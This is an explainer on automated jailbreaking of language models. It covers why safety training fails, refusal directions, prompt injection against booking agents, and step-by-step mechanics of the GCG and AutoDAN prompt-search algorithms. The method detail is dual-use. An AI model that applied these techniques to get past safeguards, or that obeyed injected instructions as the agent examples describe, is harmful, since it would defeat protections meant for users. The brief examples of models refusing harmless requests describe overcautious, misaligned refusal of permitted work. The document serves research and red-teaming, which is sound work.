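# Automated jailbreaking of language models and agents with AutoDAN and MASTERKEY

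## Jailbreaks, refusals and agents

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to do something it should refuse under its safety rules. People wrote the first ones by hand in late 2022, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and shared them on internet forums. In 2023 researchers began to build programs that write them. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *AutoDAN*, improved handwritten jailbreaks with a search that imitates natural selection. Deng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, trained a language model to write new ones for commercial chatbots. Each program has the same name as its paper. Jailbreaks can do more harm now because companies increasingly run language models as agents, which plan, call tools such as a browser or a payment service, and act over many steps.

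### How a model comes to refuse

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The software around the model draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so a reply of several hundred words comes out one token at a time. For an input of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$ and a possible reply $r_1,\dots,r_k$, the probability that the model produces exactly that reply is a product:

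$$P(r_1,\dots,r_k \mid t_1,\dots,t_m)=\prod_{j=1}^{k}P(r_j \mid t_1,\dots,t_m,r_1,\dots,r_{j-1})$$

The probability of each token in a reply depends on the whole input, so changing the wording anywhere in the prompt can change the probability of the entire reply. A refusal such as "I can't help with that" is a sequence of tokens like any other, and a model refuses when training has made that sequence a likely continuation of the request.

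Pretraining on a very large body of text teaches a language model to continue almost any kind of text, including instructions for committing fraud. Developers then add safety training, usually with two methods. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the model on example requests paired with the replies they want, including refusals. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's replies, and further training makes replies like the preferred ones more likely.

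Early measurements give an idea of the effect of RLHF. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked six models 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 kinds of use that OpenAI's policy forbade. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5, a model behind ChatGPT at the time, answered 5.3% of the questions about illegal activity and 0.7% of those about fraud. Dolly, an open model that Databricks released without RLHF, answered 77.3% and 88.0%. Size can't fully explain the difference. Dolly is far smaller than GPT-3.5, but ChatGLM, which is slightly smaller still and did go through RLHF, answered 11.3% and 34.7%.

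Even so, a provider's written policy was a poor guide to what its model refused. GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the questions about political lobbying, which OpenAI's policy ruled out, and Deng and colleagues also got answers to such questions from OpenAI's chatbots.

Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 116 jailbreak attacks and 63 defences. They report that current models often resist plainly worded harmful requests better than earlier ones did, but that this doesn't imply resistance to carefully constructed prompts.

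A chatbot can also block a request without the model refusing it. Many services run a filter, a separate program that checks the input before it reaches the model, the output before it reaches the user, or both. OpenAI's moderation endpoint, in the version that Shen and colleagues tested, checks a reply against 11 categories, such as violence and hate, and flags it if any of them applies. NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from Nvidia, uses a second language model to check the question first. The user may see the same curt apology whether the model or a filter blocked the request, but an attacker may have to get past both, since a prompt that makes the model comply can still fail if a filter catches a forbidden word in the answer. Deng and colleagues concluded that Bing Chat and Google's Bard had such filters in addition to the model. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, considers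 filters useful extra protection but cautions that attackers can target them too and that they may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor.

### The parts of an attack

The model under attack is called the target model. In an automated attack, a second language model, the attacker model, often writes or revises the prompts. A judge decides whether each attempt succeeded. The judge can be a person, a fixed rule such as a list of refusal phrases, or another model. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that the judge counts as successful.

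Researchers use quite different criteria to judge whether a jailbreak succeeded. Shen and colleagues required the reply to answer the question. If the question was how to build a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and the model only explained what a botnet is, they scored the attempt as a failure. Deng and colleagues counted an attempt to answer as a success and didn't check whether the answer was correct. The two groups' attack success rates therefore aren't directly comparable.

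An attacker with white-box access can see the target model's internals, such as its weights, its gradients (which indicate how a small change of input would alter the output) or its token probabilities. An attacker with black-box access can only send inputs and read outputs. Prompts often transfer, meaning that a prompt made for one model also works against another, so an attacker can download an open model, develop an attack with full access to its weights, and then try it on a closed one.

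### From DAN to automated prompts

The best-known handwritten jailbreak is "Do Anything Now", or DAN, which Liu and colleagues credit to a 2022 post by a user named walkerspider. It asks the chatbot to answer as a character who has no rules.

Shen and colleagues found 1,405 jailbreaks among 15,140 prompts shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites or in open datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. Most of the people who wrote them were probably amateurs, since 632 of the 803 accounts that posted jailbreaks posted only one. Another 28 accounts posted them over more than 100 days, and the most active user refined and shared 36 prompts on Discord over 250 days. Some Discord users asked others not to repost their prompts in public, to avoid detection.

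For most of 2023 the prompts worked. Shen and colleagues took 55 of them, five from each of the 11 largest families of similar prompts, and tried them on three successive versions of GPT-3.5:

| GPT-3.5 version (2023) | ASR without a jailbreak | Average ASR of the 55 prompts | ASR of the most effective prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

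The figures without a jailbreak are high mainly because the 13 categories include lobbying, legal opinions and financial advice, which GPT-3.5 mostly answered anyway. So the averages understate the effect of jailbreaks on more serious topics. On illegal activity, the figure for the March version rose from 5.3% to 51.7% with an average prompt, and to 100% with the most effective one.

Most of the prompts stopped working in the November version. The model still answered questions asked without a jailbreak prompt about as often as before, so OpenAI had apparently targeted the prompts rather than the topics. Shen and colleagues found further evidence for this when they attached the failed jailbreaks to harmless questions, such as what 1 + 1 makes, and the model refused those too, a behavior researchers call over-refusal. They suspected an undisclosed safeguard, but slightly rewording the prompts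 raised the highest ASR from 47.7% back up to 85.7%.

External filters reduced ASR less than the November update did. Shen and colleagues tested three filters on the March version, and the average ASR fell by 9.1 percentage points with OpenAI's moderation endpoint, 3.0 with a moderation model from the OpenChatKit project and 1.9 with NeMo Guardrails. The moderation endpoint reduced ASR by 43.1 points for the single most effective prompt.

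People turned to automation in large part because prompts stop working so soon. Liu and colleagues argue that handwritten prompts don't scale, because individual users craft them one at a time, and that users may not adapt them quickly when a provider updates its model. Deng and colleagues had a different problem, which was that existing prompts worked well on only some chatbots. The 85 they tried worked against OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but Bard and Bing Chat largely withstood them.

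Deng and colleagues' result seems to clash with that of Shen and colleagues, whose most effective prompt reached an attack success rate of 91.0% on Google's PaLM 2 even though people had designed these prompts for ChatGPT. Part of the gap probably arises because Shen and colleagues queried the PaLM 2 model directly, whereas Deng and colleagues queried a finished chatbot with whatever filters Google had added. The two groups also used different questions, and PaLM 2 answered 52.8% of Shen and colleagues' questions without any jailbreak.

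GCG, an earlier automatic attack that Zou and colleagues published in 2023, uses the gradients of an open model to search for a string of tokens that makes a compliant answer likely. These strings tend to be gibberish, so a simple filter can catch them by computing their perplexity, a measure of how improbable a text is to a language model. Liu and colleagues wanted AutoDAN, short for "Automatically generating DAN-series-like jailbreak prompts", to produce prompts that read as if a person wrote them. With MASTERKEY, Deng and colleagues aimed to generate prompts that would work on several companies' chatbots.

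*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) describes a user study of how people create jailbreaks, with 92 participants of varied expertise. The researchers then used the findings to build a prototype that automates the process.

Red teams, which attack AI systems to find their flaws, often on behalf of the companies that built them, are obvious users of such programs. A model that changes every few months needs testing more often than anyone can manage by hand. NIST mentions two open-source tools, Garak and PyRIT, that help developers look for weaknesses of this kind. Academic researchers use automated attacks to measure how well safety training withstands them, and commonly warn the companies concerned. Deng and colleagues reported their jailbreaks to the providers and withheld their full set of prompts until the problems had been dealt with.

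Criminals are also interested in jailbreaks. Shen and colleagues cite evidence of jailbreak prompts in underground services that target public models. Malicious users can run an attack program as well as well-meaning ones, and Liu and colleagues put their code online.

### Agents and prompt injection

NIST describes an agent as software that prompts a model repeatedly, processes each output (for example, by calling a function), and feeds the result into the next prompt. Suppose someone asks an agent to book three days in Lisbon for under 600 euros. The model first writes a plan to find a flight, find a hotel and pay. It then writes a tool call, a structured request for a flight search, which ordinary software carries out. The software adds the search results, called an observation, to the model's context, the text the model reads before its next step. If the cheapest flight costs half the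 budget, the model revises the plan, searches for cheaper hotels and reads a few hotel pages. This continues until the agent has booked everything or stops without finishing. Many agents also have a memory, a store of notes that outlasts the session, so the agent can look up this traveller's preference for an aisle seat on the next trip.

At each step the model reads one long sequence of tokens that includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the traveller's request and the text of a hotel's web page. Models don't reliably distinguish instructions from material they should only read. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents security duality*, call this failure "instruction boundary collapse". In prompt injection, an attacker exploits it by hiding instructions that redirect the agent in something it will read, such as a web page or an email. The attacker never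 needs to talk to the agent, and the victim is often the agent's own user.

People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking. Willison (2024), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", wrote a post insisting that they are different. In August 2026 he said that, as a safety problem with agents, malicious instructions hidden in outside content worry him more than accidental damage.

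Pillar Security's *the terminology problem causing security teams real risks* points out that two widely used catalogues of attacks, OWASP's Top 10 for language models and MITRE ATLAS, class jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Xu and colleagues list the two attacks as separate threats, though they trace both mainly to the same weakness. The broader classification makes some sense because both attacks work through crafted text, but it obscures whose rules the attacker has broken.

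Mia and colleagues offer a more useful rule, under which an injection counts as a jailbreak only when it gets past an explicit safety policy of the model or agent. If hidden text on a hotel's page gets the agent to choose that hotel over a better one, the attack is a prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because the agent is meant to book hotels. If the hidden text gets the agent to send the traveller's passport scan to a stranger, and the agent's safety policy forbids that, the attack is both. A traveller who types a prompt that gets the agent to forge a visa letter has jailbroken it without any hidden text.

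## Why crafted prompts get past safety training

Researchers have three main explanations for why jailbreaks work. They concern what training rewards, how small a part of a reply is changed by safety training, and what happens inside the model as it reads the prompt. The explanations are largely compatible, but they predict different attacks.

### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

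Pretraining rewards plausible continuations of text, instruction training rewards doing what the user asks, and safety training rewards refusing harmful requests. These objectives usually agree, and Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, use the term "competing objectives" for jailbreaks that set them against each other. One of their attacks asks the model to begin its reply with a cheerful sentence agreeing to help. The model tends to comply because the instruction is harmless by itself and developers penalise models for refusing harmless instructions. A refusal would then be a strange continuation, because an agreement is rarely followed by a refusal in the next sentence of the pretraining data.

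Wei and colleagues tried this on GPT-4 with 32 harmful prompts from OpenAI's and Anthropic's own red-teaming, and labelled the replies by hand. GPT-4 gave an on-topic answer to one prompt without a jailbreak, to seven when told to open with the willing sentence, and to two when told to open with "Hello!". Another attack, which ruled out the usual phrases of refusal, worked on eight prompts, but on none when they reversed its rules to encourage apologies. The numbers are small, but the controls suggest that the particular instruction matters, not just the presence of extra text. Wei and colleagues explain DAN the same way, since it gives the model dense instructions for playing a character and prescribes how each reply starts.

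"Mismatched generalisation" means a model's abilities extend to inputs its safety training never covered. GPT-4, for instance, had learned to read Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters and digits, but its safety training probably included few requests in that form. When the request and reply were in Base64, GPT-4 answered 34% of the prompts and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 answered 38%. The smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the request.

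Safety training's failure to reach encoded requests does not fully explain the Base64 result. If it did, encoding the request would have been enough, but when the reply was in plain text, GPT-4 answered only 9% of the prompts and Claude answered none. Wei and colleagues infer that the part of the reply a model has already written also affects whether it refuses.

Mismatched generalisation better explains what happened with role play. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and the study's most effective role-play prompt worked on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 but on none with Claude. Claude even refused a harmless request inside such a prompt, much as GPT-3.5 did after OpenAI's November 2023 update. But Claude's role-play training didn't carry over to other kinds of attack. For each of the 32 requests, at least one of the 28 attacks the researchers tried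 got an answer from Claude, and the same was true of GPT-4.

Wei and colleagues argue that scaling up won't remove either weakness. The RLHF objective typically penalises moving too far from the pretrained model, which builds in a trade-off between safety and plausible continuation. Larger models can also process more kinds of input, and safety training has to cover each one. They conclude that safeguards need to be about as capable as the model they protect, because a filter that can't decode Base64 can't flag a request written in it.

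A weakness of this account is that both terms are broad enough to fit almost any successful jailbreak after the fact. Wei and colleagues could only query the closed models, and they describe their confirmation as indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two failure modes a prominent hypothesis and tries to make them more precise by examining which domains of language each stage of training covered. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests mismatched generalisation by combining attack techniques that a model resists one at a time. Wei and colleagues had already found that combined attacks were the strongest, and their best one worked on 94% of the prompts with GPT-4 and 81% with Claude.

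### Alignment a few tokens deep

Why should a willing first sentence matter so much? Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, answer that safety training mostly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a reply. They call this "shallow safety alignment". The probability of a whole reply is a product, so training can make a harmful reply $h$ to a prompt $x$ very improbable by changing only its first token:

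$$P(h \mid x)=P(h_1 \mid x)\times P(h_2,\dots,h_k \mid x,h_1)$$

If the first factor is 0.0001 and the second is 0.9, the whole harmful reply has a probability of only 0.00009. But if anything gets the model to produce $h_1$, the rest follows nine times out of ten.

Qi and colleagues tested how much the opening words of a refusal could reduce harmful answers without safety training. They started each reply from the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B with a few such words. Without them, the models gave harmful answers to 68.6% and 85.4% of the 330 instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. With them, the figures fell to between 2.1% and 16.4% for Llama and between 1.0% and 14.1% for Gemma, depending on the phrase. Pretraining had evidently taught the models how to finish a refusal, so safety training only had to teach them to start one. The safety-trained Llama model started its replies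 with "I cannot" or "I apologize" in 96.1% of cases.

The researchers then compared each safety-trained model with its base version, token by token, along a set of harmful answers. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If the trained model gives token $v$ the probability $p(v)$ and the base model gives it $q(v)$, the divergence at that position is

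$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

and it is zero when the two models agree completely. It was much higher over the first few tokens than later on. The training data probably encourages this. People who write example replies have no natural reason to begin a harmful answer and then refuse, and RLHF scores replies that the model itself produces, which soon all begin with a refusal.

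An attacker who controls an open model, or uses a service that lets customers write the start of a reply, can exploit this directly by supplying the first tokens of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling. To test their explanation, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests. In half of the training examples, the reply began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer and then switched to a refusal.

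| Attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat | ASR before the extra training | ASR after it |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, on HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, on AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, on HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, on MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The extra training stopped nearly all prefilling attacks, as the explanation predicts. It also helped against repeated sampling with unusual settings, which works by giving the model many chances to open with something other than a refusal. GCG still succeeded almost one time in five, so optimised suffixes probably do more than change the opening. The model's general usefulness fell only slightly, with its win rate against a reference model going from 51.8% to 49.5%.

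Later research has mostly confirmed the pattern and tried to explain it. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, point out that training changes a model least where the model already predicts the right token. With the usual loss, $-\log p$, the push on the correct token's score is proportional to $1-p$, so a token with probability 0.02 gets a push of 0.98 and one with probability 0.99 gets 0.01. Once a reply has begun "I cannot", even a base model can predict the rest of the refusal fairly well, so safety training has less effect on those later tokens. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) adds that early tokens influence every later prediction, so they get a larger share of the training signal whichever alignment method the developer uses.

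Lyu and colleagues' formal result assumes that later tokens become almost certain. They measured average probabilities nearer 0.5 on two Llama base models, which they present as support for a weaker version of the assumption. At 0.5 the push is still half its maximum, so the argument implies that the opening tokens are favoured but the later ones are not completely neglected.

Lyu and colleagues also show that depth is only part of the problem. When they inserted a short harmful passage at a random point in a refusal, the model could switch to the harmful answer and stay with it, even after a long stretch of refusal. Models tend to follow the direction of the most recent text, so protecting the opening of a response doesn't protect the rest of it.

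Shallowness also depends on how developers train a model. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes a staged training method that suppressed unsafe answers more strongly throughout the reply. Its measure of suppression between tokens 20 and 100 was 9.0, compared with 3.3 under standard training, and the models resisted prefilling better. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that its models diverge strongly from the base model well past the opening on safety data, but only slightly on general data. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes current alignment as shallow, but its own model assesses the request before committing to an answer, and the effect of training is spread over that assessment and peaks near the decision.

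The experiments in *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) insert the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn into the middle of an answer. The model's internal state at that marker differs clearly between harmful and harmless answers, even deep into the text. So a model can be partway through a harmful answer and still have information about the harm available internally.

### The refusal direction

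At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand, called an activation. An activation is a point in a space with one dimension per number. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) asked whether refusal corresponds to a direction in this space. They averaged the activations for harmful requests, averaged those for harmless ones, and subtracted the second average from the first. The result is called the difference-of-means direction, $r$.

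The refusal score of an activation $x$ is its projection onto that direction, or how far along it the point lies:

$$r=\mu_{\text{harmful}}-\mu_{\text{harmless}},\qquad s(x)=\frac{x\cdot r}{\lVert r\rVert}$$

Suppose activations had only two numbers. Two harmful requests give (4, 6) and (6, 4), which average (5, 5). Two harmless requests give (1, 2) and (3, 0), which average (2, 1). The difference between the averages is the direction $r=(3,4)$, which has length 5, so the score is $s(x)=(3x_1+4x_2)/5$. The harmful requests score 7.2 and 6.8, and the harmless ones 2.2 and 1.8. If new wording moves the second harmful request from (6, 4) to (6, −1), its score falls from 6.8 to 2.8, close to the harmless requests. If the wording moves it to (10, 1), the score stays at 6.8, because the point has moved at right angles to $r$ and the score measures only position along $r$.

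Many researchers instead report the cosine similarity, which also divides by the length of $x$ and so runs from −1 to 1. Arditi and colleagues use "refusal score" for a different measure, which checks the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". One advantage of the projection is that researchers can compute it before the model writes anything. It is also useful when the target is an agent that calls tools.

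Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the direction $r$ from 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. Erasing this direction from the activations stopped the models from refusing most of 100 harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list three health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga might be dangerous. These interventions are stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the activations along $r$ changed whether the model refused.

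The models otherwise performed much as before on tests of knowledge and mathematics, though they did somewhat worse on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. The effect on refusals varied with the model and the system prompt. With the direction erased, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of the requests in another benchmark when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default one. The system prompt made little difference for Qwen 7B. Something besides this direction therefore seems to have supported refusals, at least in the Llama-2 models.

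The same researchers studied how one GCG-style adversarial suffix worked on the smallest model, Qwen 1.8B. They ran 128 harmful instructions with no suffix, with a random suffix and with the adversarial one. The random suffix left the activations strongly aligned with the refusal direction, but the adversarial suffix reduced the alignment to about the level of harmless requests. Attention heads carry information between tokens, and the heads that contributed most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the harmful instruction to the adversarial suffix. This account of a jailbreak is unusually concrete, but it covers only one suffix and one small model.

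### Is it really one direction?

Arditi and colleagues left open what the direction represents, and said it might be harm or danger rather than refusal. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found evidence for two separate signals in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models. The harmfulness signal is clearest at the last token of the user's request, and the refusal signal is clearest at the last token of the whole input, which includes the chat formatting after the request. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1.

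In one experiment, researchers asked models whether a harmless request could cause harm. The models were to answer "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no, so "No", usually a sign of refusal, meant that the request was harmless. Pushing the activations along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to "Certainly", as if the request had become harmful, while pushing along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". Both directions can produce refusals in ordinary use, so a task like this is needed to tell their effects apart.

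Zhao and colleagues found that adversarial suffixes and jailbreak templates generally lowered the refusal signal, while the harmfulness signal sometimes remained high. Persuasion, which rewrites a request with arguments for complying, could also lower the harmfulness signal. A detector built on the harmfulness signal therefore caught 91% to 100% of successful suffix attacks, depending on the model, but only 42% to 75% of the persuasive prompts. *HARC* (2026) finds a similar separation between harmfulness and refusal in certain layers, and reports it in five model families.

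Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute more directly the claim that a single direction controls refusal. They searched for such directions using gradients instead of subtracting averages. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found cones of these directions with up to five dimensions. A cone is the set of all mixtures of a few basic directions in non-negative amounts, and every mixture tends to affect refusal.

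Directions at right angles can still influence each other through later layers, so Wollschläger and colleagues also looked for directions where erasing one leaves the expression of the other unchanged, and found several. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more together had a larger effect than erasing the difference-of-means direction. They also built suffixes that suppressed one of these directions, and the suffixes jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so prompts can suppress at least some of the extra directions. The researchers optimised all the directions towards the same target replies, which they acknowledge may limit how distinct the mechanisms are.

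Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, offer a partial reconciliation. They computed directions for 11 categories of refusal and non-compliance, including requests that were unsafe, incomplete or beyond the model's abilities. The directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. Yet adding any of them had almost the same effect, making the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The choice of direction mainly changed the style of the refusal. Erasing the safety direction removed most safety refusals, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests in several other categories.

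A single direction therefore seems to work well for turning safety refusals up or down, though it poorly describes everything that produces them. Researchers still use it in that limited way. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) computes it for Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to study multiple-choice questions, where the required answer leaves little room for the opening words of a refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, notes that the original result was for English.

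### Which attacks each explanation predicts

The competing-objectives explanation predicts that role play and harmless-looking demands about the form of a reply will work. Mismatched generalisation predicts that models will be vulnerable to encodings, unusual languages and new combinations of old tricks. It also predicts that variants of known prompts will still work after a model is trained against the originals. This last prediction fits Shen and colleagues' finding that prompts OpenAI had apparently blocked worked again after slight rewording.

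Shallow alignment best explains why prefilling and repeated sampling work. It also explains why automated attacks can succeed with a crude goal. GCG and AutoDAN both search for prompts that make an affirmative opening likely, and a shallowly aligned model that starts this way tends to continue with much of the answer. The refusal direction implies that someone with white-box access can disable refusals without a crafted prompt, and it offers a plausible mechanism for optimised suffixes. The refusal direction is less useful for explaining persuasion, because the model may no longer represent the request as harmful.

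None of these explanations can be used to predict which wording will work. The role-play prompt that failed completely on Claude v1.3 worked on 97% of requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, and researchers only learned this by trying it. The explanations also don't account for why a particular prompt transfers between two models with different weights, beyond the general point that developers train their models in similar ways. The evidence from inside the models comes from open models, and much of the 2025 and 2026 work uses models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Arditi and colleagues cautioned that their result might not hold for the leading proprietary models, whose activations outside researchers usually can't inspect.

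## How AutoDAN searches for prompts with a genetic algorithm

Nobody can reliably predict which wording will get past a model's safety training, so an automated attack tries many wordings and keeps those that score best. GCG and AutoDAN both do this, and they score prompts in nearly the same way. Between attempts, GCG replaces single tokens, whereas AutoDAN replaces words and sentences in a prompt that a person wrote, so the result still reads as English.

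### GCG, the gradient-based baseline

In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) left the harmful request unchanged and used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) to find 20 tokens to put after it. They wanted a suffix that made the target model likely to start its reply with a sentence agreeing to help and restating the request. The restatement matters because a suffix that only changed the subject could also make the model begin with a word of agreement.

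GCG improves the suffix one token at a time. Each suffix has a loss, which falls as the agreeing sentence becomes more likely. Trying every token in the vocabulary at all 20 positions would take hundreds of thousands of model runs per step, so GCG uses the gradient to estimate which replacements would lower the loss most. It shortlists 256 tokens for each position, which gives 5,120 candidates. It then picks 512 of these at random, runs the model on each to get the exact loss, and keeps the one with the lowest loss. After 500 steps, it has tested about 256,000 suffixes.

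Zou and colleagues optimised a single suffix against Llama-2-7B-Chat for 25 requests at once, and it also worked on 84% of 100 new requests. AutoPrompt, an earlier method that chooses one position in advance at each step and tries replacements only there, reached 35%.

The suffixes also transferred to commercial models. Zou and colleagues optimised several on open models, tried them all on each of 388 requests, and counted a request as a success if any suffix worked. They succeeded on 86.6% of the requests with GPT-3.5, 66.0% with PaLM 2, 46.9% with GPT-4 and 2.1% with Claude 2. In one run, transfer improved during the first half of the optimisation steps and then got worse as the loss levelled off, which suggests that the suffix had become too specific to the open models.

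GCG takes a lot of computing. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a benchmark for comparing attacks, put its running time at 20 minutes per prompt for a 7-billion-parameter model on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip. Runs that use less computing can do badly. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) used 100 steps and a much narrower search on two models, one of them from the newer Llama-3 family, and labelled only 48 of 1,040 responses as successful.

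The main weakness that Liu and colleagues set out to fix was GCG's gibberish, which a perplexity filter can detect. For a text of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_m$, perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\log P(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 50 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain of each token as if it had 50 equally likely choices. Liu and colleagues measured perplexity with GPT-2, a small older model. GCG's prompts for Llama-2 averaged 1,028, while the handwritten DAN prompt scored 23. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) had already proposed a filter that rejects prompts with high perplexity.

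### The score that guides AutoDAN

AutoDAN uses the same kind of loss as GCG. Let $t_1,\dots,t_m$ be the tokens of a candidate jailbreak $J$ together with the harmful request, and let $r_1,\dots,r_k$ be the tokens of the agreeing sentence. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the target model starts its reply with that sentence. The fitness is the same number with its sign reversed, so that higher is better:

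$$\mathcal{L}(J)=-\log P(r_1,\dots,r_k\mid t_1,\dots,t_m),\qquad S(J)=-\mathcal{L}(J)$$

Suppose the agreeing sentence had only three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, each given the tokens before it. The product is 0.36, so the loss is about 1.02 and the fitness is about −1.02. A fitness of zero would mean the model was certain to begin its reply with that sentence.

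This score is useful even when every prompt in a batch fails. Two prompts may both get a refusal, but if the agreeing sentence has a probability of one in a thousand with the first and one in a million with the second, the search can favor the first. Someone typing into a chatbot would see only two refusals, so the attacker needs the target's token probabilities. This is one reason Liu and colleagues describe their setting as white-box. AutoDAN doesn't need gradients, which Liu and colleagues consider a poor guide to choosing whole words.

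The score measures only how the reply opens, not whether the rest contains a real answer. Liu and colleagues, like Zou and colleagues, accept this because nobody can specify in advance what the right answer to a harmful question would look like. The shortcut works as well as it does because safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply.

### Starting from a handwritten prompt

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions. In each generation, it scores them, then recombines and randomly changes the better ones to produce new candidates. In AutoDAN, each candidate is a complete jailbreak prompt.

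AutoDAN starts with one handwritten prompt of the DAN type, because random text is almost never readable, let alone a jailbreak. An attacker model, GPT-4 in the published experiments, rewrites this prompt repeatedly, keeping its logic and approximate length but varying the vocabulary and sentence structure. Liu and colleagues wanted the population of prompts to stay close to one that had worked for people, but to vary enough that the search wouldn't settle too early on a mediocre version.

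### Selecting and recombining sentences

AutoDAN alternates between recombining whole sentences, which Liu and colleagues call the paragraph level, and replacing individual words. It runs five rounds of word replacement for every round of sentence recombination.

A sentence round begins by copying the best candidates into the next generation unchanged, a step called elitism. Liu and colleagues set the elite share at 10%, so a population of 20 would keep its top two prompts. The best fitness therefore can't fall during a sentence round.

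AutoDAN fills the other 18 places with the offspring of parents that it draws at random, favouring those with higher fitness. It uses the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$P(J_i)=\frac{e^{S(J_i)}}{\sum_j e^{S(J_j)}}$$

With four candidates to draw from, the calculation might look like this:

| Fitness $S$ | $e^{S}$ | Probability of selection |
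|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.368 | 0.47 |
| −1.5 | 0.223 | 0.29 |
| −2.0 | 0.135 | 0.17 |
| −3.0 | 0.050 | 0.06 |

The middle column adds up to 0.776, and dividing each entry by that total gives the last column. Even the worst candidate has some chance of becoming a parent, so a useful sentence in an otherwise poor prompt can survive.

The middle column, $e^{S}$, is the probability that the target starts with the agreeing sentence, because the fitness $S$ is the logarithm of that probability. The best prompt in the table would get that opening 37% of the time and the worst 5% of the time, so the best is about seven times as likely to become a parent.

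Selection favors the best prompts much more strongly when the scores are far apart, as they can be early in a search against a model that rarely complies. With scores of −10 and −20, the formula makes the better prompt about 22,000 times as likely to be chosen, so nearly all the parents would be copies of it. Recombining copies produces nothing new, so the search depends on other sources of variety.

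AutoDAN pairs the parents and applies crossover to each pair with a probability of 0.5. Otherwise, both parents pass on unchanged. In crossover, it splits both prompts into sentences and cuts them at up to five matching points. For each stretch between cuts, it randomly decides which child gets which parent's text. For example, if two six-sentence parents, A1 to A6 and B1 to B6, are cut after the second and fourth sentences, one child might be A1, A2, B3, B4, A5, A6 and the other B1, B2, A3, A4, B5, B6. This seldom ruins the prose, because all the candidates descend from the same original and sentences in similar positions serve similar purposes.

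Finally, each offspring has a 1% chance of mutation, in which GPT-4 rewrites the prompt as it did at the start. In a population of 20 with 18 offspring, at least one prompt would mutate in about one out of every six sentence rounds.

### Scoring words

Sentence rounds can only rearrange existing sentences, apart from rare rewrites. Liu and colleagues found that a version with only these rounds soon stopped improving. The word rounds let the search make smaller changes.

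During a word round, AutoDAN gives each word the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, leaving out very common words and proper nouns. It then averages this result with the word's score from the previous round. For example, if a word appears in two prompts with fitness −1.0 and −2.0, its average is −1.5. If its previous score was −2.5, its new score is −2.0. Liu and colleagues call this second step momentum, and it stops one unusual round from changing the ranking too much.

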